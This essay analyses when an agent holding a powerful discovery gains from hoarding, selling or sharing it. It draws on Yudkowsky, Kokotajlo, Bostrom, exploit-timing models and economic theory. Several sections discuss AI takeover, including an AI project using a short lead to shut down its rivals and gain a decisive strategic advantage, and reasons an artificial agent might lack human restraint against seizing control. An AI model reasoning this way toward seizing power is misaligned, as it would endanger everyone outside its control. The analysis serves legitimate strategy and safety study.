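News of a discovery doesn't always speed up rediscovery. In the patent race described earlier, it could lead the rival to give up the search and rely on the old technology. The news is most dangerous to the holder when the rival has no second-best method to fall back on.

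### Quick profits and growing leads

Note 96 requires the discovery to be "rapidly reinvestable", which is a stronger condition than being quickly profitable. A trader who exploits a pricing error may make a fortune in an hour, but his gain is a one-time gain because the money doesn't help him find the next error any faster than his competitors. A lead grows only if its holder can use its gains to make further gains faster than its rivals catch up.

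Yudkowsky illustrates reinvestment with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. It doubled only every two minutes, because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about 1,200 times faster with the same return on each neutron, because the returns would have come sooner.

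The gains from a discovery can die out, like a nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron leads to less than one new neutron on average. Suppose a discovery brings a gain of 10, which makes possible a further gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total never exceeds 20, however quickly each step follows the last.

Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, one a week behind the other, as in Yudkowsky's local scenario. If their abilities double every year, the leader is about 1.3 percent ahead. If they double every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. In both cases the follower will reach the leader's present position in seven days unless somebody stops it. The lead becomes decisive in Yudkowsky's scenario because the leader uses the week to shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. Compounding makes this possible, but if the leader can't finish within the week, the follower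 will soon have the same abilities and the contest will continue.

### Leaks

Hanson had objected that innovations leak, which keeps whoever has one first from getting far ahead. He maintained this in his comment under *Surprised by Brains*, even though conflicting cultures, languages and standards often slow the spread of ideas between people.

A leak can limit a lead even if it takes months. Suppose a firm makes four discoveries a month and each stays secret for three months on average. At any time, it has about twelve discoveries that nobody else has. If it starts making forty a month and its secrets last as long as before, it will have about 120. But if secrets also leak ten times as fast, it will still have only twelve. So the lead grows only if discovery speeds up more than leakage does.

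Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, a person couldn't install a ready-made better brain algorithm. He also remarked that humans could now deliberately transfer genes between humans and chimpanzees, but only because of a large technological lead. His remark suggests that leakage can be one-sided, so that the leader can take what it likes from the others while they can't use what the leader has.

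This is a good reason to think humans would fall behind, but it doesn't explain why one AI's discoveries would fail to reach another, which is what Hanson asked. If AI designs are as incompatible as in Yudkowsky's local scenario, λ will be low even when security is poor.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that leakage would not keep up. By a soft takeoff he meant a period in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough to take over the world. He thought that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world since the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project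 or AI would get such an advantage in a soft takeoff.

Kokotajlo argued that a project wouldn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, in reply to the common objection that none could. In his model, projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them, and each progresses in proportion to the ideas it can use. The leading project can use its own secrets and everything that others publish. Its competitors may have more secrets in total, but none can use the others' secrets.

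He expected leaks to increase only a little, because people and institutions would still work much as they do now. England tried to keep the inventions of the Industrial Revolution within its borders, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. They had decades to do it and a whole economy to steal from, while a single company might need to keep its secrets for only a few months or years. Thieves also need time to use what they steal. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb.

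Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose picture of the future Kokotajlo had adopted, objected that firms fund their research by letting others pay to use their technology, so a firm that hoards its technology will soon be able to afford less research than its competitors. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies could operate for years without profits, citing DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. But in a fast-growing economy, an investor who can afford to fund the leading project one year may be unable to the next. Kokotajlo came to accept that a hoarder's lead would shrink as its relative funding shrank. He suggested that a government could solve the problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project.

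Wei Dai, another commenter, proposed that a company could sell services based on its innovations without revealing them, as Google does with its search algorithms. This considerably weakens Christiano's objection, because the company could earn money and still keep its secret.

Another commenter noted that the thirty-year figure came from large countries. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to power, since Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled it three years later.

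### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in his argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

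Suppose the world produces 10 ideas a year and a thirty-year lead, or 300 ideas, is enough to take over. A project three years ahead has 30 ideas that nobody else has. If research then speeds up tenfold everywhere, to 100 ideas a year, a three-year lead is enough, as Kokotajlo assumed. But a three-year lead is now 300 ideas, and the project's 30 put it less than four months ahead. A project that produces 10 percent of the world's ideas and never leaks any would need 27 years to get the other 270, and one that produces 30 percent would need nine.

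Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. On the numbers above, its share would have to rise during the takeoff. He also agreed with a commenter that secrets may become easier to hoard if research speeds up more than spying does, but he wasn't sure that this would be enough. He had moved towards the view that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to keep a decisive lead, which is the opposite of his original conclusion.

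This correction weakens the case for hoarding a long series of modest ideas. It does not affect the case for keeping a single discovery that the holder can fully exploit before anyone else finds it, because there is too little time for general progress to reduce the holder's lead.

### Waiting for a better occasion

Some holders can exploit a discovery in seconds but choose to wait. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies a government or criminal group that knows of a flaw in a target's computer system. If the group uses the flaw now, the target may notice and repair it. If it waits, somebody else may find the flaw, or the target may repair it anyway.

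Two probabilities describe the problem. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that the flaw will still be usable next year if the attacker doesn't use it. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still be usable if the attacker does. The stakes vary from year to year, and the attacker uses the flaw when they reach a level that it has chosen in advance. Let p be the chance that the stakes are high enough in a given year, G the average gain when they are, and w the value today of one unit next year. The value of the flaw, R, is then

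R = p(G + wSR) + (1 − p)wPR.

The two terms cover the years in which the attacker uses the flaw and those in which it waits. Solving for R gives

R = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev consider stakes that are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w at 0.9 and Stealth at half of Persistence. If Persistence is 10 percent, the attacker should use the flaw at once, whatever the stakes. If it is 100 percent, the attacker should wait for a 4 or more. High Stealth favors earlier use, because an attacker that can use the flaw again loses little by using it today. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the rare events matter far more, so the attacker should wait longer. With 100 percent Persistence, it should then wait for stakes of at least 16.

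When the stakes never change, the holder of a flaw should use it as soon as possible and for as long as possible. This applies to the holder in note 96, whose prize is the same whenever it acts. But if a holder has to wait for the right moment, the flaw may be discovered during the wait. An attack that takes five seconds after a three-year wait gives the rival three years to find the flaw, so the waiting time must be added to T in the timing rule.

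Axelrod and Iliev also consider a market for such flaws that attracts more people to look for them. Each flaw becomes more likely to be rediscovered, so its owner should use it sooner. A higher rediscovery rate is usually a reason to sell, but here it also lowers the price buyers will pay.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four previously unknown flaws. Any of them might have been repaired at any time, so the attackers had a reason to hurry, and the worm was stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months. In 2010, by contrast, China stopped exporting rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports and could probably have kept that position for years. Japan released the captain within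 three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved the export halt for a more important dispute.

The cases show how to apply the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes and the probabilities themselves, when they already knew the outcomes. In the case of China's routine cyber espionage, they infer from China's early action that it may have expected its tools to become useless soon.

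### Traders who share a secret

A holder can also take its time if nobody is competing with it. Suppose the trader in the earlier example, whose share is underpriced by 60 and rises by 1 with every unit bought, has two rounds of trading instead of one. With no competitor, he does best by buying 20 units in each round. He makes 40 on each unit in the first round and 20 on each unit in the second, for a profit of 1,200, compared with the 900 he could make in a single round.

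If a second trader has the same information, each knows the other will take whatever he leaves for later. Each buys about 18 units in the first round, which raises the price by 37 and leaves only 23 of the original 60 to be gained. A lone trader would have left 40. The two earn about 490 each, or 980 together.

Competition has used up the advantage sooner and reduced its total value. The chance to trade slowly also strengthens the case against selling the information, because the two traders together earn 100 less than one trader would alone in a single round, and 220 less in two rounds. A holder who suspects that someone else already knows the secret should speed up, even if that means accepting less for it.

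### Spies and rival inventors

The rediscovery rate also depends on how hard the rival tries, and a bigger prize gives the rival a reason to try harder. In Chen and colleagues' model, one firm can make a breakthrough and turn it into a product, while another can only develop the product. The second firm can pay to infiltrate the first, and the more it pays, the more likely it is to succeed. If it gets in, it sees everything the first firm learns as soon as the first firm learns it.

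Suppose the product is worth 100 to whoever finishes first. Each firm takes a year on average to develop it, spends 10 a year doing so, and discounts next year's gains by about 10 percent. At the moment of the breakthrough, the first firm expects about 82 if it is alone, 43 if it competes with a spy, and 29 if the spy can work twice as fast.

A larger reward always increases spying in this model. It gives the innovator more reason to do research, but it also makes the innovator more likely to have to share the result, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Chen and colleagues give a numerical example in which raising the reward eventually makes the innovator give up its research earlier.

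A larger prize can therefore raise or lower the threshold. If the prize in the running example grows tenfold and the rediscovery rate stays the same, the threshold rises from about 13 months to 15. But if the larger prize leads the rival to search or spy so hard that the rediscovery rate rises by more than about 18 percent, the threshold falls below the original 13 months or so, and the agent has less time to exploit the discovery if keeping it is to pay.

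The innovator could buy the other firm and remove the threat. In the model there is always a price that suits both, since the purchase stops resources being wasted on spying and may speed up development. In practice, the innovator has to know who the spy is, and competition law has to allow the purchase.

Independent hackers do less damage than a spying rival. A hacker who steals the breakthrough can sell it to the other firm or take payment from the innovator to keep quiet. With the numbers above, the theft is worth 43 to the other firm, and silence is worth 39 to the innovator. The other firm therefore wins the bidding but needs to pay only 39, so the hacker has less reason to break in than the firm itself would. This assumes the hacker will keep a promise to deal with only one of them.

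Chen and colleagues also consider a spy that can break in only once and sees only what is there at that moment. It finds nothing useful to steal if it breaks in too early or after the product is on the market. The spy does best to choose a random time within a certain period, which in their example runs from about the fourth week to the fourteenth month if the unit of time is a year. The innovator slows its research during this period and returns to full speed afterwards. It does the same total amount of research, but the breakthrough tends to come later.

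An inventor may publish a discovery because a rival could come up with an invention of its own. In Ponce's model, publishing helps the rival by lowering its research costs. But it also makes it harder for the rival to get a patent, because it adds to the *prior art*, the public knowledge a patent office uses to judge whether an invention is new.

Suppose the inventor earns 100 if the rival's research fails, 60 if the rival succeeds without getting a patent, and 20 if the rival gets one. If the inventor stays silent, the rival has a 50 percent chance of success, and a successful rival has an 80 percent chance of a patent, so the inventor expects 64. If publishing raises the chance of success to 60 percent but cuts the chance of a patent to 10 percent, the inventor expects 73.6. Publishing is then better, even though it makes the rival more likely to succeed. But if publishing instead raised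 the chance of success to 90 percent, the inventor would expect only 60.4 and should stay silent.

Ponce mentions Plantronics, a telephone headset maker that developed a way to reduce microphone noise but couldn't use it immediately. The company posted a description on its website to establish the idea's legal existence. Publishing brought in no payment and made sense only because a patent office or court could later refuse a rival's claim. A holder that expects no court to have power over it has no such reason to publish.

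## What it means for the two agents' goals to differ

The calculations so far have assumed that each agent cares only about its own resources. But Note 96 describes the rival only as having "differing goals", which could mean several things.

Suppose a holder wants as many staples as possible to exist. A rival that wants to destroy staples has *opposed* goals, so whatever helps the rival hurts the holder. A rival that wants to build bridges has *unrelated* goals, though it also needs steel. If the rival wants both bridges and staples, the two agents have *partly shared* goals. If it wants exactly what the holder wants, their goals are *identical*, even though they are separate agents.

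Two agents' goals can differ even when the same words describe both. If each agent wants to own the most staples, only one can succeed. Yudkowsky calls preferences like these, which refer back to whoever has them, "indexically selfish", and he doubts that every mind must develop them. He argues that humans have them for evolutionary reasons, while insect colonies, whose members share a genetic fate, don't seem to have the same trouble coordinating. Two copies of one program may therefore be allies or competitors, depending on whether the goal they were given refers to the agent that has it.

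Agents can also agree on everything except the goal. In the comments under *Surprised by Brains*, one reader suggested that competing AIs, if they were good enough, would agree on what to try next and have little to fight about. Another replied that they might agree on the best design for a successor but disagree about its goal. An AI built to raise Google's share price won't hand its resources to a better AI built to raise Microsoft's, so each has a reason to hide its discoveries.

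Unrelated goals are enough for conflict when resources are scarce. Suppose there are ten tonnes of steel, of which the holder gets x and the bridge-builder gets the rest. A holder that cares only about staples wants x to be as large as possible. A holder that also hates bridges, and counts each tonne the rival gets as a loss of one tonne, has a payoff of x − (10 − x), or 2x − 10. This also rises with x, so the two holders rank every division of the steel in the same order. If there were a thousand tonnes and each agent could use only five, the holder that cares only about staples would have no conflict with the bridge-builder.

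The two holders behave differently when the total can change. Suppose a holder can either accept a settlement that gives it three tonnes of steel and the rival seven, or start a fight that destroys all the steel. The indifferent holder takes the three tonnes, but the hostile one prefers the fight because it values the settlement at −4 and the fight at 0.

### The goal weight

The *goal weight*, θ, measures how much the holder values a unit of the rival's resources. It is 1 if the holder values that unit as much as one of its own, 0 if it doesn't care, and −1 if it counts the unit as a loss of equal size.

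If the holder gives the discovery away and each agent expects half the proceeds, the holder's payoff is (1 + θ)rV/2. Keeping it is worth qV. Giving it away therefore pays if

θ ≥ 2q/r − 1,

which is about 0.56 in the running example, where q is 0.7 and r is 0.9. The holder doesn't need to share the rival's goals completely, but it must value the rival's resources at more than half the value of its own. When the goals are identical, sharing pays whenever r exceeds q. Even then, the holder should keep the discovery from its own twin if the two would get in each other's way so badly that r fell below q.

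A binding agreement to divide the proceeds makes a sale easier to justify. The table shows the holder's share of the proceeds, assuming each agent gives the other's resources the same weight.

| Goal weight | Smallest share the holder would accept | Largest share the rival would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 100% |
| 0 | 78% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 85% | 93% |
| −0.9 | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| −1 | 88.9% | 88.9% |

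The range of deals that both agents prefer to no deal shrinks as hostility grows, and it disappears at −1. The extra 20 percentage points of success are still available there, but the agents can't both benefit when each wants only to be ahead of the other. If hostility is less than complete, both prefer some division of the extra success to no deal, provided that something holds them to it.

### Relative gains

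An agent can have a negative goal weight without hating its rival. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states focus on absolute gains, meaning how much they gain from an agreement, or relative gains, meaning how much more they gain than the other side. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, writes that neoliberal institutionalists, who are hopeful about cooperation, assume that states focus mainly on absolute gains. Structural realists, who expect conflict, assume that states care largely about relative gains. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), arguing that a state may refuse an exchange that benefits both sides because it fears the other will gain more.

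Suppose an exchange would bring the holder 10 and the rival 30. A holder with a goal weight of 0 accepts it, and one with a weight below −1/3 refuses. If the rival can transfer 10 of its gain to the holder, each gains 20, and a holder with any weight above −1 accepts. So a concern for relative gains blocks an exchange mainly when the parties can't adjust the terms, as when a technology is far more useful to one side and that side has nothing suitable to offer in return.

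Powell questions whether the disagreement is about preferences at all. In his model, states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face. To illustrate with the same exchange, suppose the holder cares only about its own resources and already has 50. The exchange would raise that to 60, but the rival's larger gain would give it a 40 percent chance of conquering the holder and taking everything. The holder's expected loss of 24 exceeds its gain of 10, so it refuses. If an attack would use up more of the rival's resources than the 24 it could expect to seize, the rival wouldn't attack, and the holder could safely accept with the same preferences.

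Yudkowsky's holder is in the first position. It could lose by selling even if it doesn't resent the rival's success, because the rival could use the discovery to take what the holder wants.

A blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), raises another objection to the contrast, that dividing a good is always relative. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after 1962. Some goodwill followed, but India had accepted less than it wanted, and China had kept what it held. Territory, like the ten tonnes of steel, is a fixed stock. An agent that cares about its own share of a fixed stock wants the same thing as one that cares about its lead, so watching them bargain over territory won't reveal which is which.

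Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but have much less effect among several. Suppose each state subtracts the average gain of all the others from its own. With two states, an exchange that brings 10 to one and 30 to the other is worth −20 to the first. With four states it is worth 0, because the partner's 30 is averaged over three others, and with eleven it is worth 7. A state also loses more by refusing when there are more states, since one that turns down every uneven bargain will fall behind those that trade with one another. In 1993 Grieco disputed the assumptions behind this result, and Snidal offered a further proof that didn't depend on them.

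Averaging helps little with the sale of a very powerful discovery. If any single buyer could use the discovery to take the whole prize, the holder has as much to fear from that buyer in a world of eleven agents as in a world of two. Averaging makes sense when the buyer's gain is one modest change among many, so it would help with the smaller improvements that many AIs sell to each other in Yudkowsky's global scenario.

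### When the rival learns something too

The value of a resource in the rival's hands depends on what the rival does with it, and even a rival with admirable goals may use it badly because of mistaken beliefs. Tomasik (2013), in *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, considers an agent deciding whether to do research that others with different values will also see. He finds that shared information tends to help the agent when the agent has more resources than the others, they currently disagree with its policies, and learning more will bring their policies closer to its own.

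Disagreement counts in favour of sharing because an opponent that changes its mind becomes an ally. If the two agents already agreed, a change of mind would make the other agent an opponent. Suppose two foundations each fund one of two programmes, and a study has an independent 10 percent chance of changing each one's mind. The smaller foundation values moving its own grant to the better programme at 10. The larger foundation is three times as rich, so moving its grant counts as a gain or loss of 30, depending on the direction.

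If they now fund different programmes, the smaller foundation expects to gain

0.09 × 10 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × (10 − 30) = 3.4.

The three terms cover the cases in which it alone switches, the other alone switches, and both do. If they now fund the same programme, it expects

0.09 × 10 − 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × (10 + 30) = −1.4.

The smaller foundation would rather nobody did the study. If the two were equally rich, the second figure would be slightly positive, at 0.2. Having more resources than the others therefore protects against losing allies. This protection isn't needed when the others are opponents, since rich opponents are the most valuable to convert.

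Tomasik applies this to two kinds of utilitarian, one more concerned with reducing suffering and the other with creating happiness. Both tend to support ending factory farming. But those focused on happiness may favour colonising space because it would allow much more pleasure, while those focused on suffering generally oppose it because it would allow much more suffering. No single goal weight describes their relationship, so the two groups might safely share a discovery about farming but not one about rockets.

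The discovery in note 96 is more like the rocket, because it makes its user more capable at what they are already doing rather than changing their mind about what to do. Tomasik's rule for this kind of research is that sharing is mostly good to the extent that it reaches those who agree with the agent, and mostly bad to the extent that it reaches those who don't. Agreement about policy matters most in the short run, and agreement about values matters most in the long run. He still recommends sharing ordinary research by default because it brings goodwill, attention and useful criticism, but these are of little use to an agent that expects to control everything in five seconds.

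Tomasik also thinks that payment can often make up for the harm. In his example, some research would be worth $1,000 to the agent that does it and $10,000 to a second agent, whose use of it would cost the first $3,000. The first agent would lose $2,000 overall, so it won't do the research. If the second pays it $6,000, each ends up $4,000 better off. Tomasik cites the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the right to decide. But if the research would be worth only $3,000 to the second agent and cost the first $10,000, no price would suit both. Tomasik's intuition is that such cases are rarer.

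They may be rare for research in general, but one would expect to find them when a discovery is very powerful. He also notes that the theorem seems to require transferable utility, meaning that one party can pass any amount of benefit to the other. The rival in the running example can't do that because it has only 1 unit.

Tomasik treats agents with unrelated goals as an easy case, in which information helps both get more of what they want. That is right for a staple-maker and a bridge-builder who each have plenty of steel. When steel is scarce, their unrelated goals can be opposed in practice, because a better way of building bridges may lead the builder to buy or seize steel that would have become staples.

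### How much is enough

The holder in the running example also values every additional unit equally, so a million units are worth a thousand times as much as a thousand. Most people value additional units less as they get more of them. A second house, for example, is usually worth less to its owner than the first, and a twentieth may be a burden.

Let u(x) be the holder's payoff from x units of resources. Keeping the discovery is worth q × u(V), and selling it for a binding share s of the proceeds is worth r × u(sV). The smallest share the holder should accept depends on how quickly u(x) rises with x.

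| How the holder values resources | Payoff from ten times as much | Smallest acceptable binding share |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to quantity | 10 times | 78% |
| By the square root of quantity | 3.2 times | 60% |
| By the tenth root of quantity | 1.3 times | 8% |
| Satisfied by 1% of the prize | no more, once satisfied | 1% |

The holder in the last row needs 10,000 units and has no use for more. It has a 70 percent chance of getting them alone and a 90 percent chance under the agreement, so it prefers one percent of the proceeds to trying for all of them. If the rival could pay 10,000 units in advance, the holder would be certain to get everything it wants. A holder that needed only 1 unit would sell for the rival's entire present wealth, although that offer is almost 250,000 units too low for a holder that values every unit equally.

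The step in Note 96 from "a larger fraction of the universe" to "higher total returns" assumes an agent that always wants more. In the five-second case, how quickly the payoff rises doesn't matter, because success is certain and even the square-root holder prefers the whole prize to any part of it. The satisfied holder gets all it needs either way, so it has no reason to sell or to refuse, which fits the strict reading of Yudkowsky's conclusion. The shape of the payoff matters when the holder might fail if it acts alone.

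An agent with a modest goal also has to protect what it wants. An agent that wants only to keep one garden forever might sell the discovery for the price of the garden, then find that the rival wants the land. If exclusive use of the discovery gives the agent a 70 percent chance of a secure garden, selling is better only if the rival is more than 70 percent likely to leave the garden alone. An agent with a modest goal may therefore try to acquire a lot of power to protect it.

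### Why human groups may hold back

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether a group with a decisive advantage would use it to take control of the world. His example is the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. He lists several reasons why human organisations might hold back, and doubts that these reasons would restrain an artificial agent as strongly.

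People and governments usually value each further gain less than the last. Bostrom observes that a person typically won't stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Both gambles break even on average, so an agent that valued every unit equally would be indifferent to them. An agent that valued resources by the square root of their amount would value the first gamble at only 71 percent of what it already has, and the second at 32 percent. Bostrom cautions that an artificial agent's goals need not have such diminishing returns.

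Human decision-makers also may not be trying to get the best expected result. They may settle for "good enough", refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think a person in their position should. He writes that this, again, need not apply to an artificial agent. Uncertainty also holds people back, since even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. A superintelligent agent might predict the outcome better and hesitate less.

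Members of a group that seizes power also risk being shut out by their own allies. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five can then shut out the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred has a reason to defend the existing rules, because almost anyone could be next. A single unified agent has no such factions. Yudkowsky assumes this unity in his argument by writing of an "agency", a term he uses to include groups as long as they are well coordinated.

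Bostrom's last reason is that conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have been appalling even for the winner. A country that could disarm all the others by pressing a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted.

Most of these doubts are that an artificial agent need not share a human restraint, which leaves open how many would. The point about cost doesn't depend on the kind of mind, since a human government with the button would also be tempted.

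The list is also about seizing control, and exclusive use is worth less to a holder that wouldn't do that. If it would use the discovery only for ordinary business worth 10,000, it can't count the other 990,000 as a loss from sharing. But it may still refuse to sell because the buyer might be less restrained. A peaceful government may have little use for a terrible weapon and still have good reasons not to sell it to a conqueror.

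### Gains that exist because values differ

Differences in goals can also create a reason to trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give one percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they value more. If Paul had Victoria's values, he would already be a vegetarian and have nothing to offer her.

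The method can work for opponents too. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The trade can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then see the two campaign donations as having the same net effect as $500 for her side. She should agree to the trade if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

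Rebecca and Christopher are completely opposed about guns, but they can trade because they both value other things, such as Oxfam's work. Two agents with a goal weight of −1 on every subject would have no shared cause to support instead.

Ord's idea suggests that whether to share the discovery may depend on what the prize consists of. Suppose half of it is land and half is sea, the holder wants only the sea, and the rival wants only the land. Alone, the holder has a 70 percent chance of getting the sea. If it shares the discovery and each takes what it wants, that chance rises to 90 percent, and neither has a reason to cheat. The goal weight is still 0 because the holder doesn't care whether the rival gets the land.

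Many resources, however, are useful for almost any goal. If the holder could burn the forests on the land to power its ships, it would want the land too. Yudkowsky's argument relies on such resources. Agents with different values gain most from trade when each wants particular things that the other can do without.

Some prizes can't be divided. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, though each would rather work alone than join the other's. Suppose working alone is worth 5 to each, and a joint project is worth 12 to the person whose idea it was and 4 to the other. Tossing a coin to choose the project is then worth an average of 8 to each. They could also agree on one project and have its owner compensate the other, which Ord expects to work better in most cases. A holder and rival could similarly agree on a lottery for control of an indivisible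 prize, if the loser would accept the result.

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. The second is especially hard to check, since Paul himself may not know. The parties' moral views affect whether they can trust each other to keep the deal. Ord points out that most forms of consequentialism, on which an act's rightness depends on its results, imply that a person should break a deal if nothing enforces it and breaking it won't harm anyone's reputation. Someone who thinks it is wrong to break a promise is a more reliable partner.

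The holder may therefore do better sharing with a stranger who keeps promises than with a rival who doesn't, even if it cares more about the rival's resources. Sharing with a stranger who would honour the 85 percent deal described earlier is worth 765,000, even if the holder places no value on the stranger's resources. If the holder instead shares with a rival who will keep whatever it can get, and values that rival's resources half as much as its own, sharing is worth only 675,000, which is less than exclusive use.

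## Why a discovery is hard to sell without giving it away

Even a buyer that always keeps its promises needs to know what it is paying for. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that this makes information hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it no longer needs to buy it. The seller can't take the information back either. A holder that explains its discovery before it is paid may therefore get nothing for it, but if it asks for payment first, the buyer has to take its word for what the discovery is worth.

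In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) give the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After he revealed his invention, the officials in charge of the reward kept changing the conditions for paying it. According to the paper, he waited forty years and needed King George III's help to get his money.

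Arrow notes that the paradox would disappear if the seller kept the legal right to the information after showing it. Without that right, a buyer may base its offer on what similar information has usually been worth. In the running example, the discovery was worth 450,000 to the rival, and the holder would have accepted anything above 250,000. Suppose only one in a thousand claims to such a discovery is genuine. A rival that can't tell genuine claims from false ones will pay at most 450, however rich it is.

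The buyer may not pay even that much. If people with a genuine discovery usually do better by keeping it, most people who offer to sell one will be frauds or have discoveries that are less useful than they claim. The runner-up in note 96 offers a billion dollars within one second, so it must somehow already know that the discovery is real.

### After the buyer has finished

The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, which lets the seller sue if the buyer uses the idea without paying. But Anton and Yao (2008) explain in *Attracting skeptical buyers* that sellers often waive confidentiality because buyers who fear a lawsuit may refuse to look at the idea.

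A lawsuit is also slow. If a buyer takes a design that would earn it 100 a year for ten years, a court order after two years stops it from earning the remaining 800. But if the buyer can earn the whole 1,000 in a week, the court can only order it to hand over money, which works if the buyer still has the money and still obeys courts. In the five-second case, the buyer has finished before the seller can call a lawyer, and by then it may be too powerful for a court to control. Fear of becoming known for stealing ideas won't restrain the buyer either, unless it expects to need other sellers afterwards.

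If the buyer pays first, the risk only shifts to the buyer. A holder that takes the money and sends something useless will have exploited the discovery itself before the buyer can respond.

### Paying the seller to keep quiet

*Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) argues that an inventor with little money and no legal protection can still do quite well by revealing the invention first and negotiating afterwards. This method needs two competing buyers. Anton and Yao explain it again in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005), where they call it the "blackmail" model.

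Suppose, as in the licensing example, that an invention would earn 900 for one firm alone or 400 for each of two. The inventor can't produce anything herself. She explains the invention to the first firm, which could then use it without paying her. But she can still sell it to a second firm, which would pay up to 400. The first firm's profit would then fall from 900 to 400, so it does better to pay her about 400 for her silence and keep 500. Her threat to sell is believable because she would profit from carrying it out. Her payment depends on the first firm's later profits, so she has a reason to stay quiet after signing.

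The threat works only while the first firm hasn't yet made its profits. Suppose the first firm can finish in five seconds and the inventor takes two seconds to notice that it hasn't paid. The second firm would then start two seconds behind. If the whole prize goes to whoever finishes first, the second firm has no reason to buy, so the inventor can't credibly threaten to sell to it.

The seller could speed up her threat by setting a program to send the invention to the second firm unless the first pays within a thousandth of a second. That might work if the second firm were as fast as the first and ready to start. But the first firm would have to pay out of what it already owned, or promise a share of a prize that perhaps nobody could collect.

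The method also suits an inventor who can't use her own invention. A holder that could have earned 900 by using its discovery alone earns only 400 once it has told a rival. It can threaten to sell to a third firm, but that would raise its income only to 450, so the rival can pay it about 50 not to sell. Either way, the holder ends up with about 450, half of what it would have earned by telling no one.

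### Revealing a part

A seller can instead reveal part of an idea to show that the rest is valuable. But a fraud can reveal everything it knows and pretend to be holding more back. In the model in *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), the seller deals with this by also posting a *bond*, money it will lose if the idea doesn't succeed.

Suppose two firms are trying to develop a product that is worth 100 to a firm if it alone succeeds and nothing if both do. Each has a 20 percent chance on its own, a seller's knowledge would raise that to 60 percent, and the seller can afford to risk 10. By Anton and Yao's formula, the seller should publish enough to raise both firms' chances to 40 percent and then let them bid for the rest. The winning bidder pays the seller about 73 if it alone succeeds, and otherwise the seller pays it 10. The buyer has a 36 percent chance of being the only one to succeed,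 so the seller expects to make 20.

A seller whose knowledge gives only a 40 percent chance of success could publish everything it knows to pass as the better-informed seller. But the buyer would then have only a 24 percent chance of succeeding alone, and the contract would be worth only 10 to the seller on average. The seller would also make 10 by honestly revealing less, so it gains nothing by bluffing.

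The better-informed seller's earnings depend heavily on the size of its bond. If it had nothing to risk, it would have to reveal everything and would earn nothing. If it could risk 20, it would earn 40, the full value its knowledge adds.

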